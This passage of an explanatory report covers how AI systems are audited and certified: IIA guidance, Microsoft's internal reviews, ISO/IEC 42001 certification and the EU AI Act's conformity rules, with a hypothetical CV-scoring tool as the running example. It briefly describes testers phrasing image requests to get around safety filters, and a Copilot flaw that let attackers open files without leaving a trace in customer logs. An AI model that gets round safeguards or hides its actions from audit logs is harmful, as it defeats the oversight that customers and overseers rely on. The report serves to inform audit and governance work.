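Many of GAO's questions begin with "to what extent", so the auditor answers with a description and needs a criterion from elsewhere to reach a verdict. The guide is more specific about what evidence to collect, which helps an auditor who has never examined an AI system.

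The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, wrote its guide for internal auditors in organisations of all kinds. The IIA's *Global Perspectives* (2021) describes an earlier edition with three components: AI strategy, governance and "the Human Factor". The IIA (2024) updated the guide to cover generative AI and added more on governance and ethics. The core of the new edition covers governance, management and internal audit, and draws on the IIA's "Three Lines Model". In that model, managers control the risks of the activities they run, specialists such as compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both independently. Microsoft's product teams and its Office of Responsible AI would roughly correspond to the first two lines.

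The IIA provides a checklist for starting to assess how an organisation approaches, uses, manages and reports on AI, and it expects auditors to adapt it. At the employer, an auditor might first ask whether anyone keeps a list of the AI tools in use, whether the CV tool is on it, who approved the purchase, and whether the board has ever seen the tool's results broken down by sex. These questions are broader than GAO's and require less technical knowledge. The IIA has since added questionnaires for management, audit committees and boards, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center*.

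Auditors who use the IIA's guide aim for "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. This seems the right aim for software whose behavior may change after the audit.

### Evidence that internal checks change products

Microsoft has described in some detail how it tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, launched in late 2025. The team first tested the model with its safety filters off and found it could produce some harmful images, especially when testers phrased their requests to get around its safeguards. They turned on filters for requests and images, tested again, and added more detectors for borderline cases. A child safety review then found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some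 harmless images.

This supports the argument for internal audits, because an outsider testing the finished product would not have seen the model without its filters and could not have filtered the training data or adjusted the threshold.

Other reviews led to narrower changes. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for its user, must get approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Copilot Health answers medical questions. More than 250 clinicians evaluated it before release, and the team designed it to ask follow-up questions when a user leaves out something important. Microsoft limited the first release to selected American adults.

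These are Microsoft's own accounts of cases that it chose to publish. The company also reports that experts advised on nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the year to June 2026, but that total does not show how many products Microsoft changed, delayed or dropped as a result. Those numbers would be more informative, because a review process that never stops anything may be a formality.

For a study published in 2022, two outside researchers, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, spent 12 months observing the drug maker AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit, which compares an organisation's conduct with ethical principles. Much earlier writing on such audits had concentrated on metrics, but AstraZeneca's main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large company: getting decentralised teams to follow the same standards, deciding what the audit should cover,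 communicating the changes to staff, and measuring the outcomes. The difficulty of measuring outcomes matters most here, because a company that cannot tell what an audit changed will struggle to show that it was worth doing.

### A company marking its own work

The main objection to internal audit is that a company can take it only as far as is convenient. Under Microsoft's Goal F2, the product team chooses the groups, the metric and the maximum difference allowed. Under the SMACTR method, the company chooses which products to audit and decides what to do with the report. An employee who finds a serious fault a week before launch may also come under pressure to call it minor.

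Raji and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management". They note that in industries where internal audit has worked well, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, it is only one part of a wider system of checks. A company that copies an aircraft maker's internal audits without an equivalent of the aviation regulator should not expect the same results.

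Publishing the records does not fully answer the objection either. In 2024 Anna Kawakami, Daricia Wilkinson and Alexandra Chouldechova reported on interviews with 19 people from government, law and civil society about model cards and other documents that AI companies produce. The interviewees valued the documents, but many worried that relying on them could shift power towards the companies and make it harder for outsiders to protect the public.

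Outside auditors need internal records too. An auditor who arrives two years after the CV tool's launch cannot observe how the developer chose its training data. They can read the datasheet, if there is one, and compare it with the test results and what the engineers remember. Hiring an outsider would not make up for missing records, and outside auditors can have conflicts of interest of their own.

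A security fault in Microsoft's Copilot illustrates both the objection and the reply. Outside researchers discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the log that customers rely on to see who has done what. Microsoft's own checks had not caught this before release. But the company also kept more detailed internal logs, the only records that could show how far the fault had been exploited. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the customer log.

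Some companies also invite outsiders to examine their checking process, which requires less access than auditing every product. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) notes that the company holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot.

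## Certifying how an organisation manages AI: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An outside body can audit a company against the standard and issue a certificate, such as those Microsoft has for its Copilot products. NIST's framework and the OECD's guidance do not offer certification.

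The certificate covers the company's AI management system. Companies have long held similar certificates for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). One argument for certifying the organisation is that AI systems change, and some keep learning while people use them (ISO/IEC, 2023, introduction). A test result may no longer hold six months later, but a company with good procedures should notice the change and respond. Another is that the same requirements can apply to a bank, a hospital and a software company, whatever AI they build or use.

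### What the standard requires

The requirements are in seven clauses, numbered 4 to 10, and an organisation has to meet all of them.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the CV tool's developer might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role in relation to its AI systems, who has an interest in them, and which activities the management system covers | A written scope, such as the design, testing and sale of CV-scoring software |
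| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out | A policy approved by the chief executive, and a named head of AI risk |
| 6. Planning | Define acceptable risk, assess and treat risks, assess effects on people and society, and set objectives | A risk register, an impact assessment that considers rejected applicants, and a target impact ratio |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, make sure staff are competent, and keep documents in order | Training records for the engineers who test for bias |
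| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at set intervals or when something significant changes | Assessments dated before each major release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, and have top management review the system | Test results, an internal audit report and minutes of the review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct any failure to meet a requirement and deal with its causes | A note of a missed bias test, why it happened and what changed |

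ISO/IEC 42001, like NIST's framework, lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, but an auditor can fail a company that has set no risk criteria or assessed no impacts. Clause 9 also requires internal audits, so a company has to audit itself before an outside auditor will certify it.

### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. The controls include a process for staff to report concerns, a record of where data came from, event logs that run at least while the system is in use, and a way for outsiders to report harm.

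A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It starts from its own risks, decides how to treat each one, and identifies the controls it needs. It then compares these with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing, and can add controls of its own. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A company can justify an exclusion by showing that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary and that no law or other outside requirement calls for it.

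The employer that buys the CV tool, for example, could leave out the control on managing development data because it doesn't train models. Even if it left out the four controls on impact assessment, it would still have to do an assessment, because clause 6 requires one.

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), a national edition with identical text, shows how much this guidance leaves to the organisation. For example, fairness is an objective that an organisation might choose. If it does, it should build fairness into its data collection, training and testing, perhaps by requiring a particular tool for detecting bias. The guidance on testing mentions "acceptable error rates" but gives no figures. When a system misses its targets, the organisation should reconsider or manage the shortcomings of the system's intended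 use. An organisation doesn't have to explain in its statement of applicability why it set aside any of this guidance.

When NIST compared its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, it listed only two matches for its subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias. Both were guidance on assessing impacts, one on individuals and groups and the other on society, and neither contains a test that a system could fail.

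### Impact assessment: ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard published in May 2025, explains how to carry out an impact assessment (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is guidance, so a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following it.

Half of the guidance covers when to do the assessment, who is responsible, which uses count as sensitive or restricted, who approves the result and how to keep it up to date. The other half covers what a full record should describe, which is the system's intended and unintended uses, its data and model, the places and languages in which it will operate, the people it affects, the likely benefits and harms, foreseeable misuse, and the measures taken in response. According to *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), a summary by BSI, Britain's national standards body, the standard also includes a template and classifies harms and benefits under headings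 such as fairness, safety and privacy.

The developer of the CV tool might record that an employer could use it for jobs or in languages that nobody had tested. It might then sell the tool only for the jobs it had tested. The record would make it harder for the developer to claim later that it had never thought of the problem. But the developer would still decide how serious a harm must be to stop a release.

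### A certification audit from start to finish

Most of the audit procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the rules for bodies that certify any kind of management system. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added rules specific to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). Suppose the developer of the CV tool has 80 employees and wants a certificate.

The developer first decides on the scope, which can be a single department, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group. The developer could include the team that builds the CV tool and leave out another that makes staff-monitoring software. This is legitimate, but a customer who sees only "certified" on a website might assume that the certificate covers both.

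The certification body then works out how many days the audit will take, based on factors such as the size and complexity of the management system. It must also ask whether the developer will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need this material to do an adequate job, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access. Otherwise, the developer may withhold it, so a certificate is not proof that an auditor examined the code or the training data.

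The audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors read the AI policy, the scope, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability, and check that internal audits and management reviews are under way. They do this to find out whether the company is ready for Stage 2, and a developer with serious gaps can fill them first.

In stage 2, the auditors visit the company, or sometimes work remotely, to check whether staff do what the documents describe. They interview people and sample records. If the developer released 12 versions of the CV tool in a year, an auditor might pick four and ask for the impact assessment, bias test and approval for each. The auditor might also ask an engineer what the AI policy means for their work, because the standard requires staff to know.

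The auditors classify each failure to meet a requirement as a major or minor nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. If none of the four versions had an impact assessment, that would be major. One missing signature would probably be minor, although several minor failures on the same point can add up to a major one. The certification body can issue a certificate only after the developer has corrected any major nonconformities and the body has verified the corrections. For a minor one, the developer needs only an acceptable plan to correct it.

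Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate identifies the scope and the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services.

A certificate lasts for up to three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, which samples part of the management system and follows up earlier problems. Before the certificate expires, they carry out a fuller audit to renew it. They can also make unscheduled visits, for example to investigate a complaint. The certification body can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or narrow its scope.

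### Who checks the certification bodies

Anyone can set up a business that sells AI certificates, so customers need some way to judge the certifier. Accreditation bodies, usually national organisations such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), assess whether a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006 contains the requirements they use to assess certifiers of AI management systems.

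Under its rules, each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's work related to AI, and 24 hours of training that covers AI management systems. Before acting as an auditor, they must also have experience auditing other management systems. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to affected people back to the part of the management system that failed. One year of AI work is not much for someone who may have to judge a developer's bias tests, though team members can divide the required technical knowledge among themselves. During a transition period of up to two years after 2025, team leaders can count information security audits in place of the AI audits they would otherwise need.

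Certifiers may not advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". These rules stop certifiers from assessing their own advice, but the client still pays the certifier.

Accredited certification for AI is still new. UKAS ran a pilot in 2025 with a first group of seven certification bodies, and another 12 were working on applications. In November 2025 BSI, which sells certification and publishes standards, became the first to receive UKAS accreditation (BSI, 2025). It already had accreditation from the Dutch body, and it added an American one in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). LRQA, another member of the UKAS group, has since announced its own accreditation.

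BSI has warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits. It has a commercial reason to say so, but it is still sensible for customers to check the certifier's accreditation as well as the company's certificate.

### Who holds a certificate, and for what

Large technology companies were among the early holders. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four of its AI services, including Bedrock, its platform for building applications on AI models. Microsoft's certificates also cover named products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025. The Amazon and Anthropic certificates both came before ISO/IEC 42006. According to *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certification body DQS, the number of certified organisations is still growing.

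When a certificate's scope names a product, it means that auditors examined the management system within which the company develops or runs that product. Readers can easily mistake this for an assessment of the product itself. A customer learns more from the scope and the statement of applicability than from the certificate's existence. The standard requires a company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a customer may have to ask for them, and a rejected job applicant is unlikely to see them.

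A certificate also does not prove that a system complies with the law. The AIQI Consortium points out that ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers how an organisation works, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates individual systems, and European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the Act.

### Certifying the process or the product

Critics of management-system certification object that a certified company can still sell an unfair or unsafe product. The company sets its own targets, as it does under NIST's framework. If the CV tool's developer chose a minimum impact ratio of 0.70 and the tool scored 0.75 in tests, an auditor who considered 0.70 too low would have no clause to cite against it, unless a law or contract required a higher figure. If the developer had never made fairness an objective, the auditor might have no figure to check.

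A stricter target would not entirely solve the problem. If the developer had chosen 0.80 and recorded 0.75, ISO/IEC 42001 would require it to consider corrective action. But the standard also allows designated managers to accept the risk that remains after treatment. They might decide that 0.75 was good enough for now, and if they followed the company's procedure for accepting risks, the auditor would have little reason to object.

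An organisation may be certified before there are any results to examine. The AIQI Consortium advises that a new company may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational, if its policies, procedures and governance structures are in place and it can produce evidence of them.

Defenders of the standard can reply that it requires more than paperwork. The organisation must evaluate its performance as well as follow its procedures, and the standard defines "performance" to include the results of using AI systems. Its impact assessment must consider individuals, groups and society, as well as foreseeable misuse. If the developer of the CV tool never considered how the software might affect women, an auditor could reasonably question whether the assessment was adequate. Management must also approve in writing any risk it accepts, and an executive may be less willing to sign off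 on a ratio of 0.75 than to leave it unexamined in a spreadsheet.

They can also point out that a product test has its own weaknesses. A certificate based on the developer's test before sale would be misleading if an employer then chose a cut-off that gave a much lower impact ratio. A developer with a well-run management system is more likely to catch this, because it has to monitor the software in operation, give users the information they need and assign responsibilities. But if the certificate covers only the developer, the auditors will not examine how the employer sets the cut-off. The employer would need its own management system, or at least someone who checks the ratio.

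Certification is reasonable evidence that a company looks for problems and has staff responsible for responding to them, but it is weak evidence that a particular tool is fair, because the company sets the targets and can accept a poor result. An employer choosing between two CV tools should therefore ask a certified developer for its fairness target and latest test results, and should be wary if the developer will provide only the certificate.

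ISO and the IEC do not present the certificate as a substitute for checking products. ISO/IEC 42006 explains that a separate product certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work. Under such a scheme, an auditor might rely on the certificate for the developer's procedures and spend the time saved on testing the CV tool.

### Tests and trust marks for the system itself

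Singapore's AI Verify focuses more on the AI system. The Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022 as a testing framework with a software toolkit. A company runs technical tests on its own model for fairness, explainability and robustness (how well the model handles unexpected inputs). The company also answers questions about its processes and gathers supporting documents. The framework covers 11 principles, several of which, such as accountability and human oversight, depend on these process checks because software cannot measure them.

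The toolkit produces a report on the results. AI Verify does not set ethical standards or a pass mark, and a report does not guarantee that a system is free of bias. If the employer ran the fairness tests on its own applicants' data, it would learn how the CV tool treated men and women at its chosen cut-off, which it could not learn from the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It would still have to decide whether any difference was acceptable. Because companies can run the tests themselves, a reader of the report has to trust that they chose suitable data.

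A trust mark goes further by giving outsiders a simple label. Papademas and colleagues examined the 24 marks in the OECD's catalogue of tools, looking at the stages of an AI system's life they covered, whom they were for and their aims. The marks include certification programmes, some of which may cover a company's processes as well as its products.

The marks most often covered testing and validation, followed by operation and monitoring. Far fewer covered planning and design, or collecting and preparing data. The researchers warn that checks at the later stages can come too late, because a fault in the data may be expensive or impossible to repair once the system is finished. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the earlier stages better, with five controls on data and others on design. The tests behind a mark might show that the finished CV tool scored women lower, while an audit of the developer's data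 controls might find the cause in the CVs it chose for training.

Transparency, fairness and robustness were prominent aims of both the marks and the wider set of tools, while explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability received much less attention. The researchers suggest that developers have focused on what is easier to measure or more in demand. For instance, a company can improve transparency by publishing a description of its CV tool, yet be unable to explain why one applicant scored 62 and another 71.

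Most of the marks were for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and required skills such as programming and data management. Few were for policymakers or public bodies. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use the marks largely to regulate themselves. The researchers recommend linking marks to legal or contractual requirements, adding independent audits, and involving policymakers and representatives of end users.

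The study has limits that weaken its findings. The researchers used the OECD's own labels without checking them, and the catalogue may leave out schemes that nobody submitted. With only 24 marks, a few additions could change the pattern. The researchers counted which subjects the marks covered but did not test how strictly anyone applied them, so a mark that lists fairness as an aim could still have a very low threshold, or none, for the CV tool.

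## Legal requirements checked before sale: the EU AI Act

The developer of the CV tool could ignore every framework described so far and still sell its software. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, rests on the view that principles bind a company only when the law bars it from selling products that don't meet them. EU law has long treated toys, lifts and medical devices this way. The manufacturer must show that its product meets the legal requirements and attach the CE mark before selling it. Most regulators have issued ethics guidelines and other non-binding texts for AI (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*), but the EU chose binding rules.

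The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are built into products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices. Others stand alone and are high-risk because their purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, after a delay that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026.

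Article 6 exempts some systems that perform a "preparatory task". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. A program that scores CVs almost certainly does this, so the developer probably can't claim the exemption, even if its tool only prepares for a human decision.

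### Human oversight: from the 2019 guidelines to Article 14

In 2019, the Commission's expert group published seven requirements, the first of which was "human agency and oversight". Recital 27 of the Act lists all seven as non-binding principles, but Article 14 makes oversight a legal duty.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, spot faults, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

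Suppose the CV tool showed recruiters only the applicants above the cut-off and deleted the rest. Recruiters could not reverse a rejection, so the design would break Article 14. An auditor could confirm this in a few minutes by asking a recruiter to restore a rejected applicant. The same design would have gone against the 2019 guidelines, but nobody could have fined the developer for breaching them.

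The Act does not specify how much oversight is enough. The measures must be "commensurate" with the risks, and overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A recruiter using a CV-screening tool might review every rejection, one in ten, or only those that applicants complain about. A recruiter with three seconds for each CV would have the power to override the tool but would seldom use it.

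When a remote biometric system identifies someone, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An auditor can easily check compliance with a rule this precise, but it may suit some deployers badly, which is presumably why the Act contains so few like it.

### The requirements for high-risk systems

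Article 14 is one of seven articles that set requirements for the system itself. Most of them specify a task but include a word or phrase that somebody still has to interpret.

| Article | What the provider must do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system | The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" |
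| 10. Data | Examine the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and address them | Data must be "sufficiently representative" |
| 11. Technical documentation | Compile a file before sale and keep it up to date | Little, because Annex IV lists the contents |
| 12. Record-keeping | Make the system log events automatically | Which events are "relevant" |
| 13. Transparency | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Operation must be "sufficiently transparent" |
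| 14. Human oversight | Let people monitor, override and stop the system | Measures "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Make the system perform consistently and withstand errors and attacks | An "appropriate level" of each |

Article 9 comes closest to a test with a pass mark. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has already defined. The CV tool's developer could not, for example, measure an impact ratio of 0.75 and then set the minimum at 0.70. An auditor could check this by comparing the date the threshold was recorded with the date of the test results. But the developer still chooses the metric and the threshold, which need only be "appropriate" to the tool's purpose.

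Article 10 also obliges the developer to look for bias, whereas fairness is an optional objective under ISO/IEC 42001.

Looking for bias can require sensitive data. Employers usually know an applicant's sex, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health or religion. The amended Act allows developers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This permission already applies, so developers can prepare before the main rules take effect.

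### Separate duties for the developer and the employer

The developer must also run a quality management system, which Article 17 divides into 13 parts. These include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing and data management, a process for reporting serious incidents, and a framework assigning responsibilities to managers and staff. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough, because the standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's.

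The employer's duties are lighter. It must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it controls the data going into the tool, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the tool puts people's rights at risk, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. An employer that puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it can take on the developer's duties as well.

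Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect, the likely harms, how humans will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the authorities of the results.

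A city council that bought the CV tool would have to do this assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even though an unfair rejection would hurt an applicant to either just as much. The Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Conformity assessment of the CV tool

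For stand-alone systems in every area except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Lawyers call this "internal control". The developer of the CV tool would go through these steps:

1. It decides whether the tool is high-risk. A provider that believes its Annex III system is exempt must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database anyway.
2. It builds the tool to meet Articles 9 to 15 and sets up its quality management system.
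3. It compiles the technical file.
4. It makes three checks, which Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces: that the quality management system complies with Article 17, that the file shows the tool meets the requirements, and that the actual design process and monitoring plans match the file.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the tool's compliance, and keeps the declaration and the file for ten years.
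6. It adds the CE mark, registers the tool in the EU database, and starts selling it.

The developer must repeat the assessment after substantially modifying the tool. If the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer planned and described in the file at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

The technical file is the main evidence for anyone who later checks the developer's work. Annex IV requires it to describe the tool's purpose and design, including what the developer built the tool to optimise. The file must also explain where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them. It contains dated and signed test reports, accuracy figures for the specific groups the tool is meant for, the risk assessment, the oversight measures and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. Much of this overlaps with the datasheets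 and model cards that Raji and colleagues wanted internal auditors to collect, but under the Act a missing document can be an offence.

Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the file. The 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

No outsider has to read the file before the CV tool goes on sale. The developer's own staff can write it, check it and sign the declaration.

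### Systems that need an outside assessor

A "notified body" is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products and has notified to the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 43* page sets out when a provider needs one.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in education, employment, credit and the other non-biometric areas | The provider |
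| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, which is often a notified body |

When a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a public authority carries it out instead of a commercial notified body.

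A notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file. It can inspect the training data, request or run more tests, and examine the trained model if other checks are insufficient. Its certificate for a stand-alone system lasts up to four years, and it audits the provider periodically during that time. This assessment is considerably more extensive than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which the company can often withhold its data and code.

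The developer of the CV tool could not volunteer for assessment by a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the kinds of system that notified bodies can apply to assess. The list covers AI in regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but not AI used in employment. The developer could hire a private auditor, but would still have to do its own assessment.

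The Commission can extend outside assessment to employment and the other areas without a new law from the Parliament and Council. It first has to consider how well self-assessment is preventing harm and whether enough notified bodies exist to do the work.

### What the authorities can do after the sale

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. Under Article 74 they can demand the technical file and the data used to train and test a system. They can demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other ways of checking have failed. If a system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. They can also overrule a provider that has wrongly classified its system as exempt.

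The authorities have several ways to learn of a problem. Providers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the CV tool could count. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a rejected applicant can complain to the authority and ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision. National equality bodies can obtain the developer's documents through the market surveillance authority.

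Companies that break the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small companies. If the CV tool's developer, which has 80 employees, had a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine would be €300,000.

The Commission's AI Office replaces the national authority as supervisor when the same company, or group of companies, makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, which already face audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office enter business premises, copy records, and fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day until the company complies.

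Under the Act, the CV tool does not have to undergo any outside examination until one of these authorities investigates it, which might never happen. Rejected applicants rarely know how others scored, so they would struggle to notice that a tool disadvantages women, and the employer may not have compared the scores either.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, reviews the results, and publishes a reference to each acceptable standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove that it broke the corresponding part of the law. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to make its own case that, for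 example, its data are "sufficiently representative".

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To save time, the bodies decided to let drafts with a positive result at public enquiry skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry on such a draft will have to wait for the next version of the standard.

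As of December 2026, the only harmonised standard available is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC announced it in July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the CV tool's developer follows the standard, the authorities will presume that the developer meets Article 17. This presumption does not cover the tool's data, accuracy or human oversight, because the standards on those subjects are still in development.

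The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, it requires providers to establish objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. This would help an auditor, who could ask to see the criteria. But if the final standard keeps this approach, the developer will still choose its own minimum impact ratio.

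More standards will also mean fewer outside assessments of face recognition systems. No harmonised standard covers Articles 9 to 15 yet, so a provider would need a notified body to assess such a system. Once the standards exist, a provider that applies them in full can assess the system itself.

In January 2026 the Commission was drafting interim guidelines in case the remaining standards were late again, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The guidelines would explain how the Commission interprets the law, but following them would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

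### The amended timetable

The late standards were a main reason for the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Many countries were also slow to set up their authorities. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work; a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
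| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI content by generative systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the CV tool (originally 2 August 2026) |
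| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Some rules already in force affect recruitment. A tool that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews would probably be illegal now. Employers also have a duty concerning their staff's understanding of AI, which the Act calls AI literacy. The amendments weakened this duty, so employers must now take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. EU discrimination and data protection laws apply to the CV tool regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

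Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. If the developer sold its first copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment. Most software changes too often to stay exempt indefinitely, but the exemption gives developers a reason to release products before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

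### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can support many different systems, so the Act regulates them separately. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. General-purpose models do not need a conformity assessment before sale. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show compliance, but signing does not give them a presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models.

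Three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained in an open letter that the most demanding of these duties rely on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, among other things. The Commission has started to question companies more closely, and in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments in response.

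### Too heavy, or too weak

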